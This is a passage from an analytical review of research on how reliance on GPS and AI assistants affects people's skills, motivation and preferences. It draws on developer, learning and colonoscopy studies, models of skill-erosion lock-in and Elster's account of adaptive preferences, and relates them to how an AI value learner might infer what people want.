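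Some evidence suggests that people use GPS competently, as a tool. In six of the eight experiments that measured wayfinding with GPS switched on, GPS users did better than people with other aids or none. Topete and colleagues found that people most commonly used GPS for estimates of time and traffic, which even a perfect mental map could not supply. People also reported using every function less as a place became more familiar, whether their sense of direction was good or bad. In the ten-day diaries, people in familiar places consulted GPS mainly to find out how long a journey would take, whether a shop was open or where a destination was.

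But people don't always navigate better with GPS. In the two remaining experiments, both led by Ishikawa, GPS users travelled further and stopped more often than people with paper maps. The joint skill also lasts only while both the person and the device are working. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of the Inuit, who traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrifts and the sky. GPS shows a direct route without accounting for whether the ground is safe. A traveller who relies on it too heavily may die if the device fails, whereas a driver in a city would lose twenty minutes.

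Mingon and colleagues accept that some users become passive and hand over their whole engagement with their surroundings, while others build the device into expert practice. They argue that what matters is how people use it. A driver who checks the suggested route against what she knows, and overrules it when it is wrong, contributes to the system. Many drivers probably still do this, since most satellite navigation users in the RAC's survey sometimes ignored the directions. But if a driver obeys every instruction, saying that her skill has moved into the system is hard to distinguish from saying that the app has the skill and she doesn't.

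### Which of the driver's preferences to serve

A value learner should act differently under each of these readings. If GPS has weakened the driver's skill but not changed her tastes, her earlier and later preferences agree, and the system should help her practise. It might name landmarks in its directions, as Dahmani and Bohbot suggest. The evidence for skill loss modestly supports this policy.

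If she chose the app because she never liked navigating, her earlier and later preferences also agree, but they favour leaving the directions on. A system that assumed she had once enjoyed finding her way would be trying to restore a taste she never had, and the lessons would annoy her. The surveys are as consistent with this history as with any other, so the system would need evidence of what she preferred before she had the app, even if only her own recollection, as with the clerk and long division.

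A driver's earlier and later preferences differ only if the app has changed her tastes, and navigation research has not shown whether it does. A designer who takes her present choices as the baseline assumes that the app has not changed her tastes, or that the change doesn't matter.

On the joint-system view, the relevant preferences are about how the driver and the app should divide the work. Before the app, she could not have had a view on whether to use live traffic reports to plan a detour through streets she wanted to see. Her preferences then were about whether to find her own way, use a paper map or ask strangers, so they give little guidance on how to share the work with a device. A value learner would do better to ask which parts of the journey she wants to keep for herself. Her answer will still depend on what she is used to. If the app has only ever offered turn-by-turn directions,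 she may not know that she would like anything else.

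## AI assistants at work and in experiments

Most navigation researchers studied people who were free to keep using their apps. By contrast, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, asked software developers to do some of their work without AI tools. In February 2026, it reported that enough developers had avoided doing this to make the results unreliable (METR, 2026).

### Developers who held tasks back

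In August 2025, METR began a second study of how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. Its first study, which used tools from the first half of 2025, had found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The 57 developers in the second study, ten of whom had also taken part in the first, had a median of ten years' experience. Each developer listed the tasks they intended to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. METR paid the developers $50 an hour and gathered data on more than 800 tasks.

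This design works only if developers submit tasks regardless of whether they might have to do them without AI. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Other developers declined to take part, and one participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. On the tasks that were submitted, METR estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new developers took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because developers held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

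The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates this problem by describing it as a general refusal to participate. Fifty-seven developers did participate, and METR judged that the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks.

METR thinks developers withheld tasks partly because it had cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, but more because they had come to expect more from AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

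The two explanations reinforce each other, as that example can show. If the developer doesn't submit the task, she does it with AI in two hours, unpaid. If she submits it, she has an even chance of spending 20 hours on it instead, so on average she spends 11 hours and earns $550 at the new rate, or about $61 for each of the nine extra hours. At the old rate she would earn $1,650, or about $183 per extra hour. If she values her time at $100 an hour, she submits the task at the old rate and withholds it at the new one, even though her skill and tastes haven't changed.

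### What a refusal reveals

The driver changed while her app stayed much the same, but the developers' tools improved during the experiment as more developers adopted agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out whole tasks. A developer may therefore refuse to work without AI even though she hasn't changed. If programming by hand still scores 9 for her, as finding her own way once did for the driver, she will stop doing it once the AI's score rises from 8 to 12.

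Unaided work may also have become harder for a developer because her skill has faded. After delegating debugging for a year, she might need 20 hours for a task that once took her 12. METR timed each developer on whatever tasks came up in her project, so its data can't show whether she had become slower at working alone.

The developers' own remarks come closest to suggesting that their tastes changed. One compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and said "my head's going to explode" from doing too much of it. But walking is also slower, and the developer may have disliked the old way of working just as much before there was an alternative. Another, torn between helping the study and using AI, said "I really like using AI!", but a person can come to like a new tool without liking the old way of working any less.

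The developers may also have misjudged how much time AI would save them. In METR's first study, they overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Suppose a developer withholds a task that would really take ten hours by hand and eight with AI. Submitting it would have added an hour to her work on average and earned her $450. Few people would turn that down if they knew the true figures. If a value learner inferred from her refusal that she strongly dislikes programming by hand, it would be mistaking a bad estimate for a preference.

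METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might distinguish the explanations better, as free retraining would for the driver. If developers still refused when the pay more than covered the extra hours, time alone could not explain their refusal.

METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026, and the median respondent would give up 29% of salary to keep AI tools for one month. Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who believes that AI has doubled her output expects to lose half of it without AI, so she could reasonably give up 29% of her salary to keep the tools even if she would enjoy the month more without them.

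METR considers the figure weak evidence. The sacrifice was hypothetical, an AI model estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location, and some people offered more than their estimated wage. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents lose their AI tools for a month. Their answers would then have consequences, but would still not separate how useful people find AI from how much they dislike working without it.

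### Fractions after the assistant is gone

METR's developers had already chosen their tools, so it is hard to separate their reasons for choosing them from the tools' effects on them. Experimenters can avoid this by deciding at random who gets an assistant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that did this, with a total of 1,222 people recruited online.

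In the first experiment, people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The second experiment was similar but began with a short fractions test. The third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The sessions lasted around 13 to 15 minutes.

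The table gives the average proportion of the last three problems that people solved or skipped.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2. Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The large gaps in Experiment 1 are partly due to how the researchers excluded people. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could meet that threshold by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the comparison group and 3% of the AI group, so the comparison group probably kept fewer people who were bad at fractions.

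Experiment 2 fixed this by excluding people on the basis of the pretest, which everyone took unaided. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping shrank from 9 points to 3, which chance could easily produce (P = 0.24). Experiment 3 found significant differences in both, but the researchers also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, since no one could have read the text that fast.

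Liu and colleagues suggest that the overall skipping result in Experiment 2 hides a difference between kinds of user. Of the people with an assistant, 61% said they mainly used it to get direct answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints or clarification and 7% for the comparison group. They also solved fewer problems (65%) than people who asked for hints (76%).

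These people chose how to use the assistant, however, and the researchers warn that this choice may not have caused the differences between them. The 37 people who said they had not used the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, while the comparison group solved 77%. Since neither group had much help from AI, the people who left the assistant alone were probably better at fractions or keener on them to begin with. The pretest found no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems. People who asked for answers may likewise have been less keen from the start.

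### What a 15-minute session can show

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation independent of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But people are also more likely to skip problems they find hard. The comparison group had just done a dozen problems by hand, while many in the AI group had copied answers. As with the driver, being out of practice could change people's choices without changing their tastes. The wrong answers suggest that practice did matter. In Experiment 1, the AI group answered 23% of the final problems wrongly and the comparison group 15%, so skipping accounts for only about half of the difference in problems solved.

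The experiments show that a few minutes with an assistant can change what people do immediately afterwards. Random assignment makes the assistant the likely cause, at least where the exclusions were fair. The researchers propose that quick answers shift people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels slower and harder. If so, the feeling may fade quickly or build up over months of daily use. The researchers tested people straight after removing the assistant, and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

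Showing a lasting loss of desire would take a different experiment. Researchers would have to let both groups practise until they were equally good, wait some weeks, and then see whether the former AI users still chose to work alone less often. They would also need a task that people already wanted to do, because people paid $2.60 to do fractions may never have had much desire to do them.

Other trials have had different results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of such experiments, describes a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later.

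As in Experiment 2, how people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also covers a trial by Fan and colleagues in which 117 people wrote essays. ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned or to their intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake.

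### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning a new skill. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

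The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to do it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but chance could explain the difference.

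Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Twelve people relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, and their three patterns had average scores of 24% to 39%. Another twelve asked for explanations or worked from conceptual questions, and their patterns averaged 65% to 86%. The highest average came from only two people, who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood. As with the people who asked for hints about fractions, they may have been more interested. The researchers expect a greater loss from agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat assistant does.

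These programmers had never learned Trio, so they had no skill in it to lose. They resemble the child who grows up with a calculator, except that they had years of experience programming by hand. They had no past preferences about Trio for a value learner to infer, but it could infer whether they had generally wanted to understand the code they wrote.

The study provides little evidence about desire. Both groups reported high enjoyment, and the programmers without AI felt that they had learned more. This is some evidence that AI did not spoil the task, but half of the programmers did that task with AI, and their answers do not show how keen they would have been to do the next one alone.

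Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies are more suggestive. On the first recruitment platform, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after a stricter warning. Unlike METR's developers, who withheld tasks openly, these people broke a rule. Their behaviour is just as hard to interpret, though, because anyone paid to finish a task has a reason to finish it quickly.

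### Boredom after ChatGPT

In a set of experiments, Suqing Wu and colleagues measured how people felt about working alone after using AI. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) reports that they gave about 3,500 people ordinary office assignments, such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second without it, while others did both unaided. After working with ChatGPT, people reported an 11% drop in intrinsic motivation and a 20% rise in boredom.

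Deskilling is an unlikely explanation here, because a person who lets ChatGPT write one performance review will not have forgotten how to write an email a few minutes later. The result points to a change in how the work feels, and it is the best evidence so far that automation can affect desire directly. The navigation studies and the fraction experiments could not separate such a change from a change in skill.

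The finding is still evidence about a mood rather than a lasting change in taste, since boredom with a second task might pass by the next morning. The participants may also have found unaided writing dull only compared with what they had just been doing. Fan and colleagues detected no difference in motivation, but with 117 people they could have missed an effect of this size.

The researchers attribute this to people feeling less in charge of the first task and so less connected to their work. If they are right, how the work is divided should matter more than whether AI is used. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* supports this for creative writing, where a passive role in the early stages can lower satisfaction and quality, perhaps most for stronger writers. Wu and colleagues recommend that the AI draft an outline of a performance review and that the manager write the rest.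 An assistant that followed this advice would be protecting the manager's motivation by doing less than she might ask for, and it would need some reason to think she would approve.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

In the cases so far, the person who used the tool also bore most of the loss. That is not true of doctors who perform colonoscopies. They pass a camera through the bowel and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the video.

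Budzyń and colleagues (2025) asked how getting used to AI affects doctors' detection rates when they perform colonoscopies without it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 as part of a larger trial that used it on some dates and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Zhou (2025) reviews the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

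The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and his colleague Marcin Romańczyk said that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, and that it pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". The rate may have fallen because doctors searched less actively. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy video when AI was marking it.

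The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. Zhou points out that it is unclear how patients came to be examined without AI in the second period, and that the paper omits how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. There were also too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately, so the remark about most of them is hard to rely on. Some of the known differences between the patients don't help explain the drop. For example, the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate.

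Other measures were less alarming. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not quite statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advised against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill. In a later exchange of letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

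Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require a laboratory result.

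| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before they had it, but the trial was not precise enough to rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Several inexperienced doctors also did few examinations in the last phase.

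Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely. A habit of waiting for the marks on the screen might last only as long as the marks keep coming back. This would be a change in attention more than a loss of ability, and a hospital could reverse it fairly easily.

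### Losses that fall on patients

If the drop in detection in Poland was real and AI caused it, doctors found no adenoma in about six patients per hundred in whom they would have found one before. Pedersen and colleagues note that higher detection rates are associated with a lower risk of later bowel cancer and death. When doctors lose some skill, their patients bear the risk and probably never learn of it.

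This limits what the doctor's preferences can settle. Suppose she used to take pride in searching by eye and now prefers to let the AI do it. A value learner that served her earlier preference might switch the AI off, even though she may find more with it on. If it served her later preference instead, it might let her unaided skill decline, even though she will sometimes have to work without the AI. Neither policy accounts for what happens to the patient.

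Whether AI helps patients depends on the doctor's detection rates and how often AI is available, not on how she feels about searching by eye. To use invented figures, suppose that a doctor who has never used AI finds adenomas in 28% of examinations, and that once she is used to it she finds them in 32% with AI and 22% without. If AI is available for half of her examinations, she averages 27%, and her patients would have been better off if the hospital had never bought it. If it is available for 80%, she averages 30%, and they are better off with it. At 60%, she averages 28%, the same as before she used AI.

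Hospitals could also try to keep both rates high. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that a doctor who no longer has to scan every frame can pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of doctors' performance with and without it.

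A doctor might dislike those practice sessions, and her wishes should count when a hospital decides how to arrange them, but they should not decide whether she keeps up a skill her patients depend on. Programmers can be in the same position. Shen and Tamkin worry about people who must check AI-written code but can't find its errors, and any errors they missed would harm the code's users. For colonoscopy, at least, the patients' side of the problem is simpler than the doctor's, because using the AI may have changed what she wants from her work, while her patients still want their adenomas found, as they did before she adopted it.

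## How skill loss can lock in reliance

A hospital can order its doctors to practise without AI, but most people decide for themselves how much to practise. Someone who relies on a tool practises less, so her skill fades. Working without the tool then becomes less worthwhile, which gives her another reason to use it, and she practises even less. The driver went through this cycle when her effort rose from 4 to 7 and she kept using the app on roads she used to know.

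Good evidence supports the separate steps. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which the loss of unused skills grew from almost nothing just after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year. Mental skills that depend on accuracy faded faster than physical skills that depend on speed. According to Krakauer, there is also strong experimental evidence that people hand over more work when they are less competent, and that relying on a tool makes them more likely to rely on it again. The evidence that the whole loop can leave people in one of two lasting states, skilled or dependent, is weaker. It comes from aviation, and Krakauer rates it as moderate and indirect. The case for lock-in therefore rests mainly on mathematical models of what would happen if the steps reinforced one another.

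### A population that copies its peers

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Renaud Lambiotte of the University of Oxford models a population in which each person does a task either unaided or with AI. A person's skill, s, lies between 0 and 1. Unaided work pays s, so a full expert earns 1 and someone with no skill earns nothing. AI-assisted work pays a benefit, b, which is the same for everyone. Skill changes over time according to how the person works:

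- Working unaided: ds/dt = λ(1 − s)
- Using AI: ds/dt = −λs

Practice raises a person's skill toward 1, and reliance on AI shrinks it toward 0, both at a speed set by the rate λ. As an illustration, Lambiotte supposes that people reconsider how they work about once a week and that skill adapts over about five weeks. An expert who switched to AI would then lose half her skill in three and a half weeks.

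When people reconsider how they work, they look at one randomly chosen peer. If that peer works the other way, they switch with a probability of 0.5 + 0.4 × (the peer's payoff − their own). When using AI has a payoff of 0.6, an expert who meets an AI user switches 34% of the time, and an AI user who meets an expert switches 66% of the time. People see the peer's payoff, but not the payoff they would get after switching. An AI user who copies an expert gets only the payoff that her own faded skill can produce.

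Lambiotte's results depend on how fast skill adjusts, λ, compared with how often people reconsider their behaviour. The ratio ρ is 2λ divided by the rate at which people reconsider. In the weekly illustration, people reconsider once a week and λ is one-fifth per week, so ρ is 0.4. When ρ is small, people switch back and forth before their skill can adjust, but when it is large, they stick with one way of working long enough for their skill to adjust to it.

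### Why returning is harder than adopting

In a population of experts, everyone working unaided earns 1. A lone AI user earns b, so AI use spreads only if b is above 1.

In a population that has relied on AI for a long time, nobody has any skill left. Someone who stops using AI earns almost nothing at first and improves only while she holds out. As her skill grows, others become more likely to copy her and she becomes less likely to give up. Anyone who copies her also starts with almost no skill. Unaided work therefore spreads only if each holdout wins over more than one person, on average, before going back to AI. Lambiotte shows that this happens exactly when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time she holds out, is greater than b.

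That average is easy to work out if payoffs hardly affect copying. A holdout surrounded by AI users copies one of them about every second week, so she lasts two weeks on average, while her skill needs about five weeks to adapt. Her average skill is 2/(2 + 5), or 0.29. The general formula is ρ/(1 + ρ). When payoffs matter as much as Lambiotte assumes, the least skilled holdouts give up soonest, which raises the threshold slightly:

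| Time for skill to adapt | ρ | Experts adopt AI if b is above | Reliant people return if b is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 0.4 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 weeks | 0.8 | 1 | 0.49 |

If skill never eroded, both thresholds would be 1. Erosion leaves the adoption threshold at 1 but lowers the return threshold, so for any b between the two thresholds, a population stays as it started, whether expert or reliant.

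The return threshold depends on how quickly people relearn, not on how quickly they forget, because holdouts start with no skill either way. Faster forgetting lowers the level of adoption at which a population tips into reliance. With b at 0.6 and ρ at 0.4, this tipping point is 59% adoption, but it would be 48% if people forgot twice as fast and 71% if they forgot half as fast. Training that speeds up relearning could therefore make a return possible, while slower forgetting would only raise the tipping point.

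These tipping points apply when people's skills have already adjusted to how they work. Otherwise, the outcome also depends on who has the skill. Lambiotte simulated populations that all began with 70% adoption and an average skill of 0.6. Some returned to unaided work, while others ended up relying on AI completely. Skill among people working unaided contributed about three times as much to a return as skill among AI users, because AI users' skill kept eroding.

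### A price cut with permanent effects

Lambiotte also simulated a temporary increase in the net benefit of using AI, such as a period of low prices. As an invented example, suppose AI-assisted work is worth 1.3 and a subscription costs 0.7, so b is 0.6. The vendor cuts the price to 0.1 for a few months, raising b to 1.2, and then restores it.

| Stage | AI pays | Unaided work pays | What most people do |
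|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 0.6 | Nearly 1 | Work unaided |
| During the cut | 1.2 | Nearly 1, then less as skill fades | Switch to AI |
| After the cut | 0.6 | Very little at first, up to 1 with practice | Stay with AI |

In these simulations, people made 2% of their decisions at random, so there was always someone to copy for each way of working. These random choices narrow the range in which both patterns can last to between 0.48 and 0.82, which still includes 0.6. Lambiotte counted a population as locked in if most people were still using AI 400 weeks after the boost ended. When the boost lasted 15 weeks, all 20 simulated populations went back to working mostly unaided. When it lasted 16 weeks, 30% of them were locked in, and at 17 weeks or more, all of them were. If people forgot at a quarter of the speed, the boost would have to last about 37 weeks to cause lock-in.

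The people left using AI are worse off by their own unchanged standard, because they earn 0.6 where they used to earn nearly 1. Any of them could escape by practicing unaided. Someone starting with no skill would earn more unaided than with AI after about four and a half weeks, and would have made up her earlier losses after about 11 weeks. But people in this model don't look ahead, and most who try working unaided give up within two weeks. The trap is partly due to short-sightedness, so people who plan further ahead might avoid it.

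### One learner and a better AI

One person alone can fall into this kind of trap. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a single learner who faces many similar tasks and delegates a share of them, p, to an AI. Her skill, θ, and the AI's skill, a, both range from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect performance.

- Skill: dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]
- Delegation: dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

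In the skill equation, her skill rises with the tasks she does herself and falls with the tasks she delegates, and Δ sets how strongly disuse lowers it. In the delegation equation, (1 − θ)² measures her errors and (1 − a)² measures the AI's. She delegates more whenever the AI performs better than she does, and κ sets how quickly she adjusts.

If her teacher fixed the share of tasks she delegates, her skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. With Δ at 2 and 30% of tasks delegated, that level is 0.54. When she adjusts the share herself, the two stable outcomes are full skill with nothing delegated and no skill with everything delegated. If she and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, the threshold is one-third of her tasks. She recovers fully if she starts by delegating slightly less than that, and loses the skill altogether if she starts by delegating slightly more.

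A better AI can make the second outcome more likely. For a learner who matches an AI with a skill of 0.8, the dividing line is at one task in nine. Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill never moves the line in the learner's favour, and that a good enough AI would make any given learner dependent. She might see nothing wrong, because the AI's improvement makes delegating attractive to her.

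They also prove that a learner who starts out worse than the AI eventually performs worse than she would have without it, even if it helps her at first. This gap closes if she eventually reaches full skill. The proof relies on the assumption that practice eventually makes any learner perfect and that the AI is never perfect. It doesn't apply to tasks on which the AI is better than she could ever become.

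Huang and Vishnoi's learner is short-sighted too, since she responds only to current performance. Making her count the future value of her skill has the same effect as making the AI less capable, so she can recover from a wider range of starting positions. But foresight may not be enough. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model people who weigh the value of their output against the effort it takes. More AI assistance raises output at any given level of skill, but it also leads people to put in less effort and so build less skill. In the long run, this loss can outweigh the help. Aouad and colleagues report that most of their findings also hold for people who look ahead.

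### Keeping some skill while using the tool

The loop weakens if people keep practising while they use AI, for example by asking for hints and doing the rest themselves. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) uses a model much like Lambiotte's, except that an AI user's skill falls towards a floor, η, which can be above 0. In the simplest version, a reliant population returns to unaided work once the payoff from AI drops below η. With a floor of 0.7, the price cut would have no permanent effect, because once the payoff from AI returned to 0.6, people would immediately get a higher payoff from working unaided.

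A higher floor narrows the range in which reliance can lock in, but it removes the trap completely only if other forces also work against reliance. One such force is crowding, in which AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar results. Another is people switching at random. If an expert earns 1, Frigerio and colleagues find that lock-in is possible only when

(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m,

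where c is the strength of crowding and m is the rate of random switching. With their values of 0.25 for c and 0.002 for m, the trap disappears once AI users keep about 73% of full skill if ρ is close to 0, or about 47% if ρ is 1. Without crowding or random switching, they would have to keep all of it.

More varied AI output makes AI-assisted work more distinctive, but it also reduces the crowding that limits reliance. In one example, reducing the similarity of AI output by 60% lowered the return threshold from 0.79 to 0.65 and hardly changed the adoption threshold.

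Designers can also build tools that work better for skilled users. Lambiotte calculated that if full skill adds 0.4 to the payoff from AI-assisted work, the range in which both patterns persist shrinks from 0.24 to 0.05.

Learning the skill before getting the tool may also help. In Krakauer's model of a single user, someone who never learned the skill ends up dependent once the tool's availability passes about 38% of its maximum, while a well-trained user stays competent until about 87%. This gives some support to teaching arithmetic before handing out calculators. Krakauer finds that prior training gives no such protection with tools that hide their workings, such as satellite navigation. But he gets this result by assuming that a tool's transparency limits how much skill its user can ever have, even if she does all the work herself. That assumption looks too strong for satellite navigation,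 since a driver can turn the app off and learn the streets.

### Choices without approval

In all of these models, people value results the same way throughout, yet a whole population can end up choosing the tool. Their later choices are therefore weak evidence that they approve of relying on it.

A value learner that inferred preferences only from choices would misread Lambiotte's population. Before the price cut, it would infer that people prefer working unaided when the payoff from AI is 0.6. After the cut, when the payoff from AI is again 0.6, it would infer the opposite and might conclude that their tastes had changed. If it then used their post-adoption choices as its baseline, it would keep supplying AI to people who get a payoff of 0.6 and could get 1.

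People in the model copy a peer without knowing what they would earn by switching, so someone can use AI for years without ever having compared it with working unaided at full skill.

A value learner that tracked skill as well as choices could explain the behaviour before and after the price cut with a single set of tastes. It could then recommend 11 weeks of practice whichever baseline it used. Similarly, it could recommend retraining to the driver if her skill had faded but her tastes had not changed.

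But not everyone who relies on a tool is trapped. The models also leave out the possibility that a person comes to like a task less as she loses her skill at it. If so, restoring the skill might not be enough to get her to take up the task again.

### When lock-in does no harm

These models show that skill loss could lock people into reliance, but not how often it does. Lambiotte, Huang and Vishnoi, and Frigerio and colleagues did not fit their parameters to data on real users, so the threshold of 0.32 and the 17-week price cut are not forecasts. Lambiotte found that lock-in still occurs under other rules for copying, but at different thresholds.

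Assuming that skill falls to zero is also extreme. Even if AI caused the whole drop in detection among the Polish colonoscopists, they still found adenomas without it at 79% of their earlier rate. Three months may have been too short for the full loss to appear, though, and Frigerio and colleagues note that some skills may become harder to relearn after long disuse, which would make the trap worse. Krakauer suggests testing this directly by making a tool more available to the same people and then less available again. If he is right, they should keep relying on it at levels of availability that had not made them dependent while availability was rising.

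Even real lock-in does no harm if the tool is better and stays available. If AI always yielded 1.2, and experts didn't value the work for its own sake, they would gain by adopting it and would never need the skill they lost. The clerk who gave up long division is in roughly this position. But if the AI worked only 80% of the time, and people without skill got nothing when it failed, they would average 0.96, which is less than an expert gets unaided. At 90% they would average 1.08 and still be better off with the AI.

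People who keep some skill in reserve lose less when the tool fails, but they need practice to keep it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that can keep workers involved in tasks that its AI does better. The firm gives up some output now, but the workers are more capable when they have to take over. If workers can't leave, the firm involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn. It involves workers less if they can leave and take their skill with them, unless they are strongly drawn to jobs that build skill.

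## Adaptive preferences in philosophy and economics

The models of lock-in hold people's tastes fixed, so the same standard applies before and after they adopt the tool. No single standard applies if a person comes to care less about a task because she can no longer do it well. Philosophers have argued about such preferences since the 1980s, mostly in connection with poverty and oppression. Economists have a related worry that progress is hard to measure if it changes what people want.

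### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known account of adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he would never get them, so his indifference does little to justify keeping them from him.

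Elster had worked out much of the account in an essay, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), which describes adaptation as a process that happens without a person's awareness. Wanting what she can't have is painful, and the pain goes away when she stops wanting it, but she never decides to stop. Someone who understands why she is frustrated and sets out to want different things is doing what Elster calls character planning, which the Stoics and Buddhists recommended.

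Adaptation also tends to lower a person's opinion of what she can't have, often further than necessary, while character planning tends to raise her opinion of what she has. In Elster's example, a man in an imperfect marriage can dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him.

Adaptation also differs from wishful thinking, because it changes how a person values her situation rather than what she believes about it. A driver who wrongly says she knows the roads as well as ever has a false belief. If she used to love finding her way and now says it was never much fun, she may have adapted.

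### Telling adaptation from learning

People also change their minds because they learn something. Elster discusses the economist Amartya Sen's point that farm workers who are reluctant to move to the city for higher wages would not necessarily always dislike it. If a worker moves and comes to prefer the city, he may have learned what life there is like, or he may just have got used to it. To tell which, Elster imagines sending him back to the farm. If he had only got used to the city, his old preference should return, but if he had learned something, going back would not by itself undo the change. Elster allows for exceptions, since some addictions are irreversible and further learning can overturn what a person learned before.

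He proposes two other tests, one of which concerns freedom. If a person knows she is free to do something and free not to, then necessity cannot have produced her wish to do it, though other disreputable causes could have.

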